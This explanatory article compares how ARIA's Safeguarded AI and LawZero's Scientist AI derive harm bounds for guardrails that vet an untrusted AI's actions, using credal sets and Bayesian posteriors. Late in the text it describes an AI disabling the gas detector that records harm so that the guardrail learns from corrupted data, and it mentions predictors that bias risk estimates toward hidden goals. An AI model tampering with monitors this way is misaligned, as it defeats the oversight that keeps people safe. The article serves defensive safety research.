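# Sets of probabilities or a single posterior: harm bounds in Safeguarded AI and scientist AI

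## What problem are both approaches trying to solve?

In AI safety, a guardrail is a check that runs before each action an AI system takes and blocks the action if its estimated risk of harm is above a threshold. Researchers in two programmes are trying to give such checks a mathematical basis. One programme is Safeguarded AI, run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. The other is Scientist AI, the project of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the nonprofit he launched in Montreal.

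Both approaches seek a harm bound, which is a number that the true probability of harm from an action does not exceed as long as certain stated conditions hold. They differ in how they represent uncertainty about the world. Scientist AI uses a single probability distribution over possible theories of the world. Safeguarded AI is also meant to allow sets of distributions, for cases where there is no good reason to settle on one. This choice can determine whether an action goes ahead.

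### A check before every action

No developer can test a general AI system on every input it might meet. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) therefore suggest checking each action for safety while the system is in use. An AI that need not be trusted proposes an action. A world model, a formal description of how the world responds to actions, gives the probabilities of the possible outcomes. A guardrail uses these to calculate the probability of harm and rejects the action if it is too high. The AI can then propose something else, or a safe fallback can take over.

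In the simplest case, action *a* in situation *s* leads to one of several next states *s′*, and the calculation is a sum over those states:

P(harm | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × P(harm | s′)

If an action has a 0.98 probability of leading to a harmless state and a 0.02 probability of leading to a state that is harmful half the time, its probability of harm is 0.01. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues treat harm as a yes-or-no event and otherwise leave its definition open. Developers could even define it in ordinary language, and the system would then also be uncertain about what the wording means.

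Doing nothing can also be dangerous, so some versions of the check count only the risk that acting adds. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) compare the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), if the system answers and if it abstains. In *Safeguarded AI*, the ARIA programme's thesis of May 2026, Ammann mentions an upper bound on harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". The examples below use the plain probability of harm.

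### One framework, two programmes

The two programmes share a framework that David "davidad" Dalrymple, Bengio and others set out in a position paper of May 2024, under the name "Guaranteed Safe AI". It has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world.
- The safety specification describes, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a certificate, open to audit, that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

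In the guardrail calculation, P(s′ | s, a) comes from the world model and P(harm | s′) from the specification, and the verifier compares the result with the threshold. The proof holds only relative to the world model, so a flawless proof about a poor model of a power station gives no assurance about the power station itself.

ARIA published its first thesis for Safeguarded AI in early 2024. The programme began in the middle of that year and is due to end in late 2027, with backing of £59 million according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Dalrymple, its first director, is now a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme since before it began, has taken over as director. The early plan centred on a "gatekeeper", ARIA's word for the guardrail. *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (ARIA, 2024) describes it as an AI that keeps other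 AI agents within agreed limits for a given job, such as balancing an electricity grid or optimising clinical trials. Ammann writes that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has since become less likely, and the money now goes mainly into tools for mathematical modelling and proof, with cybersecurity as the first application. Developers of these tools must still decide how a world model should represent uncertainty.

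Bengio began the work that became LawZero in the spring of 2024, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. The organisation launched in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, as Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) had set out the research plan a few months earlier. It describes scientist AI as a world model that generates causal theories to explain observations and an "inference machine" that answers questions using those theories. Scientist AI is meant to have no goals, since a predictor with goals might bias its risk estimates to achieve them. One proposed use is as a guardrail around less trustworthy agents. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio writes that the guardrail would need to assess only whether a proposed action is likely to cause harm, and reject the action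 if so.

The two programmes are closely related. ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* announced that Bengio would advise the British programme and traced both lines of work to the 2024 position paper.

### Why nobody knows the true probability

The difficulty is that the true value of P(s′ | s, a) depends on the process that generates the data, and we have only a finite record of what that process has done. Many theories, meaning complete candidate accounts of the world, can fit the same record and still disagree about an action nobody has tried. More data helps, but not always enough. In a talk, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, Bengio points to results from the study of causality showing that some ambiguity would remain even with infinite data, because nobody can carry out certain interventions, such as experiments on the sun.

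Acting on a single theory that fits well can be dangerous, even without any evidence against that theory. Bengio's talk illustrates this with a robot facing two doors and two theories that are equally compatible with everything it has observed. Under the first theory, people die if the robot goes left, and it gets cake if it goes right. Under the second, it gets cake if it goes left, and nothing in particular happens if it goes right. If the robot picks one theory at random and acts on it, it has a 50% chance of picking the second and going left. The first theory is true in half of those cases, so the chance of a fatal outcome is 25%. A robot that keeps both theories in play would go right, because nobody dies under either theory if it does. Keeping track of all the theories is harder in realistic problems, which have exponentially many.

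A system that keeps several theories has to combine their predictions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues picture a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows who. Averaging the members' estimates of harm works if the majority agrees with the correct member, but it can go badly wrong if that member is in a small minority that foresees harm. Taking the highest estimate avoids this, because it cannot be lower than the correct member's, but it also lets one member with an alarming theory veto nearly anything. Real theories also differ in how well they fit the data, so scientist AI's guardrail takes the worst case only among theories that remain plausible.

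### Averaging over theories

The Bayesian way to keep many theories is to give each one a weight. A theory's prior is its weight before the data come in. If a coin is either fair or double-headed, and nothing favours one or the other, each theory might get a prior of 1/2. Bayes' rule then multiplies each prior by the probability of the data under that theory, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

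P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

The rescaled weights are the posterior. A double-headed coin always gives five heads in a row, and a fair coin does so with probability 1/32, so after five heads the posterior probability that the coin is double-headed is 32/33, about 0.97.

The posterior predictive is the probability of an event averaged over all theories, each weighted by its posterior. For heads on the sixth toss, it is 32/33 × 1 + 1/33 × 1/2, or about 0.985. The simplest guardrail in *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment* blocks an action when the posterior predictive probability of harm is above the threshold.

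### Sets of distributions

All of that needs a prior, and sometimes there are no grounds for choosing one. Uncertainty is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight, when nothing justifies a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the standard example of an urn of ninety marbles, where thirty are red and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The chance of drawing red is 1/3, which is ordinary risk. The chance of drawing blue could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and nothing known about the urn justifies choosing one value in that range.

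A credal set represents such a state of belief by a set of probability distributions. The set is closed, meaning it includes its own boundary, and convex, meaning any weighted mixture of two members is also a member. For the urn, it contains every distribution that gives red probability 1/3 and divides the remaining 2/3 between blue and yellow. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. For blue these are 0 and 2/3. The upper probability of an event equals 1 minus the lower probability that it doesn't happen.

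Learning with a set of probabilities differs from learning with a single posterior over theories. Under the standard rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the learner applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set separately and drops only those that gave the evidence a probability of zero. A distribution that fits the evidence badly stays in the set and can still determine the upper probability, because the rule doesn't weight distributions by how well they have predicted.

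### When a bound holds

A harm bound is valid if the true probability of harm does not exceed it, and tight if it is close to that probability. For an action whose true harm probability is 0.01, a bound of 0.012 is valid and tight, a bound of 0.6 is valid but loose, and a bound of 0.005 is invalid. A bound of 1 is valid for every action, but a guardrail that relied on it would block them all. The bounds of Bengio, Cohen and colleagues are valid only with some probability, and a designer who wants to raise that probability must generally accept a looser bound.

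Those results also assume realizability, which means that the true process is among the theories the learner considers and has a prior above zero. This assumption fails in the coin example if the coin is bent and lands heads three times in four. The first tail rules out "double-headed", and from then on the learner is wrongly certain that the coin is fair. Credal sets require a weaker form of realizability, since an upper probability is valid only if some member of the set gives the event at least its true probability. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which a single hypothesis can be a set of distributions, is an attempt to weaken the assumption.

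An honest estimate can still be wrong. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues state their safety guarantee relative to the posterior, and leave open whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to capture the relevant hazards. Similarly, the safety case in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) covers the danger that the predictor develops hidden goals, but not one-off honest mistakes.

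### The reactor

For example, an AI that helps run a chemical plant might propose running a reactor at higher pressure, which would raise output. Harm here means an uncontrolled release of the reactor's contents, and the guardrail's threshold is 0.05. There are three candidate theories about the state of the equipment.

| Theory | Probability of harm at higher pressure | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
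| Sound vessel | 0.001 | 1/3 | 0.90 |
| Worn seal | 0.01 | 1/3 | 0.09 |
| Hidden crack | 0.20 | 1/3 | 0.01 |

Because the priors are equal, the posteriors depend only on how well each theory fits the plant's records. Those records are ninety times as probable if the vessel is sound as they are if it has a hidden crack.

The posterior predictive probability of harm is

0.90 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.0038

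This is far below 0.05, so a guardrail that uses the average allows the higher pressure.

If a credal set contains the three theories and all their mixtures, the upper probability of harm is 0.20, because no mixture can give a higher probability than the highest one given by the theories in it. This is four times the threshold, so a guardrail that uses the upper probability blocks the action.

Neither calculation contains a mistake, and both start from the same three theories. If the vessel is sound, the bound of 0.20 is valid but two hundred times the actual risk, and the plant loses output unnecessarily. If there is a crack, the average of 0.0038 understates the risk more than fiftyfold, and the guardrail has allowed an action with a 0.20 chance of causing a release.

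## How does Safeguarded AI represent what it does not know?

ARIA wants a modelling language in which a world model can contain single probabilities, sets of probabilities, or both. It has kept this aim since 2024, through a change of director and a large change of plan. So far it has worked out the mathematics of such sets in much more detail than how to choose the numbers in them.

### The plans of 2024

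In the programme's first thesis, Dalrymple (2024) proposed that developers describe an infinite family of conditions that an AI system might plausibly meet, and deploy the system only if its probability of unsafe behaviour stays below a limit in every one of them. The conditions have no weights, so a single condition that seems unlikely can block deployment. The hidden crack in the reactor example blocks the higher pressure in the same way when the guardrail uses the upper probability.

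Dalrymple wanted models to combine "probabilistic (Bayesian) uncertainty and nondeterministic (Knightian) uncertainty within one monad". In programming language theory, a monad is a standard way to add an effect such as randomness to a program, with fixed rules for chaining its steps together. With one monad for both kinds of uncertainty, an engineer could give a pump a known failure rate, leave the operator's behaviour unspecified, and still define exactly what the combined model predicts.

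Dalrymple does not use probability throughout because some spaces of possibilities have no natural way to spread probability evenly over them. This problem can arise even with simple quantities. An engineer who knows only the largest possible size of a crack could spread probability evenly over its length or over its area. If cracks of all sizes have the same shape, the chance that the crack is more than half the maximum length is 1/2 in the first case and 3/4 in the second. A credal set can include both distributions.

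Programming-language researchers already use such sets of probability distributions. In *noDice* (2026), a language for probabilistic programs, a nondeterministic coin flip stands for the set containing the distribution that always gives heads, the one that always gives tails, and every mixture of the two. The mixtures are needed because without them the meaning of a three-step program could depend on whether the first two steps or the last two are combined first. *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (2024) also uses closed convex sets of distributions as the meanings of programs. Dalrymple noted that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, the researchers behind infra-Bayesianism, had independently arrived at much the same structure while working on AI safety.

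One difficulty with these monads, raised at the programme's first workshop in December 2023, is that the order of two steps can matter even if neither uses the other's result. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and an unknown process picks heads or tails. If the pick comes first, it matches the toss with probability 1/2, whichever side is picked. If the toss comes first, the pick might depend on it, and the probability of a match could be anything from 0 to 1. A modeller therefore has to decide which events each unknown can depend on, and this decision can greatly change a harm bound.

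In April 2024, ARIA's call for theory proposals offered up to £3.5 million for the first year of research on the language. ARIA argued that probability alone "lacks sufficient epistemological humility" and defined correctness over a class of models. Under every model in the class, the probability of harm must stay within a limit that society accepts. ARIA described credal sets as "an elegant baseline" for combining chance with nondeterminism, and included imprecise probability, the general theory of such sets, among eleven themes it welcomed.

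This framework covers both kinds of uncertainty, and ARIA has not rejected Bayesian methods. In the same call, it warned that it was unlikely to fund approaches with "substantial conceptual friction with a probabilistic approach". A single distribution is a credal set with one member, so a Bayesian world model fits into the framework without changes. Dalrymple also planned to train AI systems to help engineers do Bayesian updating on their measurements.

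### What changed by 2026

Ammann kept the aim in the May 2026 thesis but stated it more briefly. The framework should support "both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty", and Ammann lists moving from probabilistic to imprecise probabilistic models as one way to widen the range of systems that engineers can verify. Ammann no longer mentions the single monad, and none of the seventeen items on the reading list is about imprecise probability or infra-Bayesianism.

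The machine learning part of the programme changed more. ARIA had set aside £18 million for an organisation that would fine-tune AI models to build world models, search for proofs and train controllers that are easy to verify. ARIA was still inviting proposals in April 2025, but its programme page now lists the area as cancelled "as part of a strategic pivot". Ammann explains that AI had progressed faster than expected, and that the £18 million went to tooling. The plan is now for fleets of general-purpose AI agents to do much of the modelling and proving with ARIA's tools.

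Cybersecurity, the first application under the new plan, will probably not test the ideas about Knightian uncertainty much. Ammann's example of past success is seL4, an operating-system kernel that held up under sustained attack after its developers formally verified it. A proof that a kernel meets its specification needs little or no probability. Sets of distributions matter more for physical plants and scientific models, which Ammann places later in the plan. Ammann expects that researchers in fields such as climate modelling and epidemiology may need "richer representations of uncertainty".

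### Research on credal sets

As of August 2026, ARIA lists 22 theory projects, 15 active and 7 closed. None has imprecise probability in its title, although ARIA names the field among the kinds of expertise it brought together. The project with the clearest link to it is Kosoy's "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", which is now closed. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) acknowledge ARIA's support in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, which studies a learner that repeatedly chooses among options. Each of the learner's hypotheses gives only a credal set for the outcome of an option, and in every round an adversary picks a distribution from the true hypothesis's set. Sam Staton of Oxford leads an active project on categorical probability and co-wrote a reference page on convex sets of distributions that Dalrymple cited in 2024.

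*A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets* (Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian, 2026) uses domain theory, a branch of mathematics in which objects represent partial information and better approximations lead towards an exact answer. A large credal set carries little information, and a subset of it carries more. The interval from 0 to 1 gives no information about a probability, the interval from 0.01 to 0.03 gives some, and a single number specifies it exactly. The paper also allows for partly described events. For example, an engineer might have decided that a large release of gas counts as harm and a trace does not, without settling the cases in between.

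*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) singles out this emphasis on refinement and convergence. Refinement is useful for harm bounds because the highest probability in a subset cannot exceed the highest in the full set. If engineers prove a limit for the full set, they do not have to prove it again when better data let them shrink the set.

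### Dalrymple's coin

Kosoy and Pathak refer readers to Dalrymple for situations in which probabilities are not enough. In July 2026, Dalrymple gave an example involving a coin with a bias of more than five percentage points in an unknown direction. A gambler can bet on heads, on tails, or on a fair twenty-sided die showing 12 or more, which has a probability of 0.45. Under any single distribution for the coin, the probabilities of heads and tails add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more and the die is never the best bet.

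Now suppose that whoever controls the coin can predict the bet and make the coin land the other way. Either coin bet would lose, so the gambler should choose the die. A gambler would not choose it using any single distribution for the coin's outcome, but would if they used a credal set with every possible bias and judged each bet by its worst case. The lowest probability of winning either coin bet is then 0.

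Critics replied that the gambler could have a theory that the coin lands tails after a bet on heads and heads after a bet on tails. Ordinary expected value then favours the die. Dalrymple answers that these are conditional probabilities, which do not amount to one distribution for the coin's outcome, and so support a wider notion of belief. This is correct, but it makes the example less relevant to guardrails. The guardrail calculation already uses P(s′ | s, a), which depends on the action, so a Bayesian guardrail can include a theory in which the world responds to what the AI does. It goes wrong only if nobody has thought of that theory. And if the coin cannot respond to the bet, the gambler can pick heads or tails at random and win half the time, which is better than the die.

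Dalrymple also proposes a common format for both kinds of belief. A belief gives every probability distribution a score from zero to infinity for how badly the distribution conflicts with the belief. A credal set gives zero to its members and infinity to everything else. A Bayesian prior gives zero to itself and higher scores to other distributions the more they diverge from it. To combine a belief with new evidence, one adds the scores. For a Bayesian, this addition reproduces Bayes' rule and leaves a constant that measures how surprising the data were under the model as a whole. Ordinary updating discards this constant when it rescales the posterior to add up to 1, although a large constant could be a sign that none of the theories fits. The format is so general that writing a belief down can be hard, and Dalrymple thinks most of the work is designing a usable language for it.

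### Checking a harm limit against intervals

The simplest way to write down a credal set is to give a lower and an upper limit for each probability. Suppose a run of a chemical process causes a leak with probability 0.01 to 0.03, and a leak causes an explosion with probability 0.1 to 0.2. Nothing else can cause an explosion. The specification allows an explosion probability of at most 0.005 per run.

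The lowest possible probability of an explosion is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and the highest is 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.006. The process fails the check, even though the midpoints of the two intervals give only 0.003. Better evidence about either step could change the result.

| Probability of a leak | Probability of an explosion after a leak | Probability of an explosion per run | Within 0.005? |
|---|---|---|---|
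| 0.02 (midpoint) | 0.15 (midpoint) | 0.003 | Yes |
| 0.01–0.03 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.001–0.006 | No |
| 0.01–0.03 | 0.1–0.15 | 0.001–0.0045 | Yes |
| 0.01–0.025 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.001–0.005 | Yes, just |

The upper limit of 0.006 assumes that both probabilities can be at their highest together, which might be impossible. For example, the plant might have to be one of two kinds. In the first, leaks are frequent but small, with probabilities of 0.03 for a leak and 0.1 for an explosion after a leak. In the second, leaks are rare but large, and the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.2. The plant's explosion probability is then either 0.003 or 0.002, so the bound of 0.006 is at least twice the true probability. Separate intervals don't record how the two probabilities are related, but a more detailed credal set could.

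Real processes have more steps, and engineers can describe them with a Markov model, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. An interval Markov model gives each of these probabilities a range. A robust Markov model allows other kinds of sets too. For a controller whose behaviour is already fixed, the upper probability of harm from state *s* is

u(s) = max Σ P(s′) × u(s′)

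where the maximum is over all distributions P in the credal set for the next state. Harmful states have u = 1 and safe final states have u = 0, and the calculation works backwards from these. In the example, u is 0.2 after a leak, and 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.006 at the start of a run.

If a state has several possible successors, their probabilities must also add up to 1, which can make the bound tighter. Suppose a leak leads to an explosion with probability 0.1 to 0.2, to a fire with probability 0.2 to 0.5, and to safe containment with probability 0.4 to 0.7. A fire later leads to an explosion one time in ten. Taking the explosion and the fire at their upper limits gives a total explosion probability of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. But containment has a probability of at least 0.4, so the three probabilities would add up to at least 1.1. The worst distribution that adds up to 1 gives 0.2 to an immediate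 explosion, 0.4 to a fire and 0.4 to containment, for a total explosion probability of 0.24.

The same method can deal with faulty sensors. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) uses intervals to describe the uncertainty in an agent's perception. These intervals define convex sets of distributions. A shield determines which actions the agent may take by finding the extreme values of linear functions over approximations of those sets.

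### What a proof certificate shows

A proof certificate is a record that lets a simple program confirm an answer without repeating the work of finding it. Dalrymple wanted powerful AI systems to search for certificates and a small, formally verified checker to test them, so that nobody would have to trust the AI. For neural network controllers, certificates can be very hard to find but comparatively easy to check.

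One kind of certificate that ARIA wants its language to support uses a supermartingale, a quantity that never rises on average. The certificate assigns each state a nonnegative number, which must be at least 1 in harmful states. From every other state, the expected number after the next step must be no higher than the current number under every distribution in the credal set. If these conditions hold, the probability of ever reaching harm is at most the starting state's number.

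For the plant with the narrower second interval, the certificate could give 1 to an explosion, 0 to a safe finish, 0.15 to a leak and 0.0045 to the start of a run. The checker then has two small calculations to make:

- After a leak, the highest expected next number is 0.15 × 1 = 0.15, which equals the number for a leak.
- At the start, the highest expected next number is 0.03 × 0.15 = 0.0045, which equals the number for the start.

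The probability of an explosion is therefore at most 0.0045, within the limit of 0.005, for every pair of probabilities inside the intervals.

The certificate proves nothing about probabilities outside the intervals. If the chance of a leak is 0.03 and the true chance of an explosion after a leak is 0.25, the chance of an explosion is 0.0075. That exceeds the limit by half, but the certificate still passes every check.

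### Where the intervals come from

In the 2024 plan, engineers and scientists would write the models with help from AI assistants, which would extract physical parameters from spreadsheets, technical drawings, scientific papers and measurements. People would audit every change to a model. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, safety will depend more on the specifications and assumptions that people must still check. ARIA is therefore funding tools that help auditors find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. Neither Dalrymple's thesis nor Ammann's gives a statistical rule for choosing the ends of an interval.

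Data alone may support only wide intervals. If a plant has had 20 leaks in 1,000 runs, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for the probability of a leak is about 0.013 to 0.031, close to the interval in the example. If 3 of those 20 leaks caused explosions, the interval for the probability that a leak causes an explosion is about 0.05 to 0.36, much wider than 0.1 to 0.2. An interval as narrow as 0.1 to 0.15 would require records of nearly 700 leaks. No operator would let that many happen, so the evidence would have to come from laboratory tests, similar plants or the physics of combustion, and someone would have to judge how well it applies.

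Intervals estimated from data also have an error rate. If two intervals each contain their true value in 95% of cases, both do so in at least 90% of cases, so a harm bound that depends on both has only 90% assurance. The certificate cannot raise this figure because it assumes the intervals are correct.

Both theses include monitoring during operation to check whether new observations are consistent with the model. For example, five leaks in fifty runs would have a probability of less than 2% if the chance of a leak were no more than 0.03, so seeing them would be a good reason to stop and revise the interval. Monitoring is much less useful for the second interval, because only leaks provide data about it, and some leaks end in explosions.

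## How does scientist AI get a worst-case bound from one posterior?

Scientist AI has a rule for deciding which possibilities a guardrail should consider, while ARIA's theses give none. The posterior ranks theories by plausibility, the guardrail keeps those near the top, and the harm bound is the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps.

In a paper at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues prove three harm bounds, one for independent data and two for data in which each observation can depend on earlier ones. All three assume realizability and a countable, possibly infinite, list of theories.

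### Independent data

Suppose every observation is an independent draw from the same process, like repeated tosses of one coin. If no two theories on the list are identical, the posterior probability of the true theory tends to 1 as data accumulate. Statisticians call this posterior consistency.

For example, suppose the true theory says a coin is fair and a rival theory gives heads a probability of 0.6. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the true theory by 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, and each tail multiplies them by 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. One head and one tail together raise the odds by about 4%. If half the tosses are heads, the odds grow by a factor of 7.7 after 100 tosses and by a factor of more than 700 million after 1,000.

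This argument isn't enough when there are infinitely many rival theories, so the proof uses a theorem Joseph Doob published in 1949. When the true theory is a random draw from the prior, the posterior converges to it with probability 1. Any theory with a positive prior has a positive chance of being drawn, so convergence must hold for each of them.

Once the posterior of the true theory is above 1/2 for good, no rival can overtake it. From then on, a simple rule gives a valid bound. For each theory, multiply its posterior by the probability of harm it gives the action. The theory with the largest product is the "cautious theory", and its probability of harm is the bound. The proof takes one line:

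posterior(true) × harm(cautious) ≥ posterior(cautious) × harm(cautious) ≥ posterior(true) × harm(true)

The left-hand inequality holds because the true theory has the highest posterior, and the right-hand one because the cautious theory has the largest product. Dividing by posterior(true) shows that the cautious theory's probability of harm is at least as high as the true theory's.

In the reactor example, the products are 0.90 × 0.001 = 0.0009 for the sound vessel, 0.09 × 0.01 = 0.0009 for the worn seal and 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002 for the hidden crack. The crack has the largest product, so the bound is its probability of harm, 0.20, and the guardrail blocks the higher pressure.

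However, the rule works only after some number of observations, and nobody knows what that number is. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues prove that it exists, but getting a rate of convergence requires further assumptions about the theories. An engineer can't tell from the plant's records when that number has been reached.

Before then, the rule can be less cautious than a plain average. Suppose a few more clean inspections lower the crack's posterior from 0.01 to 0.004 and raise the sound vessel's to 0.906. The crack's product is now 0.0008, so the sound vessel has the largest product, at 0.000906. The bound drops from 0.20 to 0.001, which is below the posterior predictive of 0.0026. If the vessel does have a crack, the bound is too low by a factor of 200.

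### Dependent data

Observations from a real plant are not independent, because equipment wears out and operators choose today's settings based on yesterday's readings. The same is true of observations from any AI agent that learns as it acts. A theory therefore has to assign a probability to every possible sequence of observations.

The posterior of the true theory may then never approach 1, because two theories can disagree about one early observation and agree about everything afterwards. But the posterior is unlikely to fall very far below the theory's prior, and the other two harm bounds depend on this.

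To see why, let W be 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory. W is large when the data have made the truth look implausible. When a new observation z arrives, Bayes' rule gives

new W = W × m(z) / p(z)

where p(z) is the probability that the true theory gave to z, and m(z) is the posterior predictive probability of z. To find the average new W, weight each possible z by its true probability p(z). The two p(z) terms cancel:

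average new W = Σ p(z) × W × m(z) / p(z) = W × Σ m(z) ≤ W

The sum covers only observations that are possible under the true theory, so the m(z) terms add up to at most 1. W therefore never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale, like the quantity in ARIA's proof certificates.

We can check this with the coin that is either fair or double-headed, with priors of 1/2. Suppose it is fair. W starts at 2. A head lowers the posterior of "fair" to 1/3, so W becomes 3. A tail raises the posterior to 1, so W becomes 1. These two values are equally likely and average 2, which is where W started.

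By Ville's inequality (1939), a nonnegative quantity that never rises on average has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare W to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever rising twentyfold, an investor could buy the share, sell if the price rose twentyfold, and make a profit on average.

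Setting k = 1/δ gives the central result that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior, however much data arrives.

For the fair coin and δ = 0.05, the floor is 0.05 × 1/2 = 0.025. After five heads in a row, the posterior probability that the coin is fair is 1/33, just above the floor. A sixth head lowers it to 1/65, which is below the floor. A fair coin has a 1/64 chance of landing heads six times in a row, or about 1.6%, which is within the permitted 5%.

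In other cases the true theory's posterior can fall almost to the floor. Suppose the true theory gives the first observation a probability of 0.05, its only rival gives it a probability of 1, and the two agree about everything later. The true theory has a prior of 0.1, so the floor is 0.005. The observation occurs with probability 0.05, and if it does, the true theory's posterior drops to about 0.0055. It stays there because no later data can separate the two theories.

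### From the floor to a harm bound

The floor leads directly to what the paper calls the weak harm probability bound. The true probability of harm equals the true theory's product of posterior and harm, divided by its posterior. The product is no larger than the largest on the list, and with probability at least 1 − δ the posterior is no smaller than the floor. So, with at least that probability,

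true probability of harm ≤ largest product / (δ × prior of the true theory)

In the reactor example, the largest product is 0.002 and the prior of each theory is 1/3. With δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.002 / (0.05 × 1/3) = 0.12, and the guardrail blocks the higher pressure.

The division makes this bound loose. It multiplies the largest product by 60 in the reactor example, and would multiply it by 20,000 with a thousand equally likely theories. The resulting bound can be far above 1, which makes it useless because no probability exceeds 1.

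The main bound avoids the division by using the floor only to decide which theories to keep. The method ranks theories from highest posterior to lowest and keeps a running total of their posteriors. A theory belongs to the plausible set if its posterior is at least α times the total so far, including its own, where the designer chooses α between 0 and 1. With α = 1, only the top theory qualifies, and a smaller α lets in more.

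The top theory always belongs to the set, so the set is never empty. For any α above 0, the set is finite even if the list of theories is infinite, because each theory added to the set raises the running total by at least a fixed percentage, and the total can't exceed 1. If α is 0.016 and the top theory has a posterior of 0.90, the set has at most seven members.

Because the running total is never above 1, any theory with a posterior of at least α is in the set. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the floor keeps the true theory's posterior above α, so the true theory is in the set. Whenever it is, the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set is at least the true probability of harm.

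For the reactor, α must be below 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.0167. With α = 0.016, the calculation is:

| Theory | Posterior | Running total | α × running total | In the plausible set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound vessel | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.0144 | Yes |
| Worn seal | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.0158 | Yes |
| Hidden crack | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.0160 | No |

The highest probability of harm in the set is the worn seal's 0.01. This is below the threshold of 0.05, so the guardrail allows the higher pressure. The three rules give very different answers from the same posterior:

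| Rule | Harm bound | Higher pressure | When the bound holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious theory | 0.20 | Blocked | Independent data, after an unknown number of observations |
| Weak bound | 0.12 | Blocked | At all times, with probability at least 0.95 |
| Plausible set | 0.01 | Allowed | At all times, with probability at least 0.95 |

If the vessel does have a crack, the true probability of harm is 0.20, and both the weak bound and the plausible-set bound are invalid. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows the data to be badly misleading in up to 5% of cases. Ville's inequality is sharper here. It implies that at most 3% of plants with a hidden crack would ever produce records that lower the posterior probability of the crack from 1/3 to 0.01.

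That 3% describes coverage, meaning how often the method fails in the long run, whereas the posterior probability that this particular vessel has a crack is 0.01. The bound is also sensitive to small changes in α. With α = 0.01, the hidden crack would have stayed in the set and the bound would have been 0.20.

The plausible set's guarantee covers every action and every moment together. However many actions the guardrail checks, the bound can be too low only if the true theory has dropped out of the set. By contrast, the separate 95% intervals for leaks and explosions gave only 90% assurance that both were correct.

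In practice, α is hard to determine because it depends on the prior of the true theory, and nobody knows which theory is true. The reactor example avoids this problem because its theories have equal priors. In general, the designer has to assume a minimum value for the true theory's prior.

### When the record of harm can be wrong

An AI system might also interfere with the instruments that record harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues consider two theories that agree on everything except the meaning of harm. One defines harm as something bad happening, and the other defines it as the instruments recording something bad. In the reactor example, the first theory would count a release of the contents as harm, and the second would count an alarm from the gas detector.

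While the detector works, both theories fit the records equally well. If someone disables the detector and a release goes unrecorded, the wrong theory fits the records better, and the posterior of the correct theory falls, perhaps sharply.

The plausible set offers some protection against this. If α is small enough, both theories are very likely to be in the set as long as the detector has never failed. If the correct theory also counts tampering with the detector as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. It has to block that attempt, because a successful one would corrupt the data the guardrail learns from.

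### The exploding bandit

To test these guardrails, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues simulated a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of ten arms and receives a reward. Each arm has a random set of up to ten features, which the agent can see. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that are on a list hidden from the agent, and random noise makes each individual reward higher or lower.

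Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory with a prior of 1/1,024. With so few theories, a computer can calculate the posterior exactly. The agent favours arms with high expected rewards, and it learns something about all the arms from every reward.

If a reward exceeds a certain level, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. This level is the expected average reward of the best of the ten arms. The arms with the highest rewards are therefore also the most dangerous, which imitates a company whose profits conflict with safety. An episode also ends after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejects all ten arms.

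The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each of four kinds of guardrail, at several thresholds:

- One used the true theory, which no real guardrail could know. It served as a benchmark.
- One used the posterior predictive probability of an explosion.
- One used the cautious theory, although the data were not independent.
- One used the plausible set, with different values of α.

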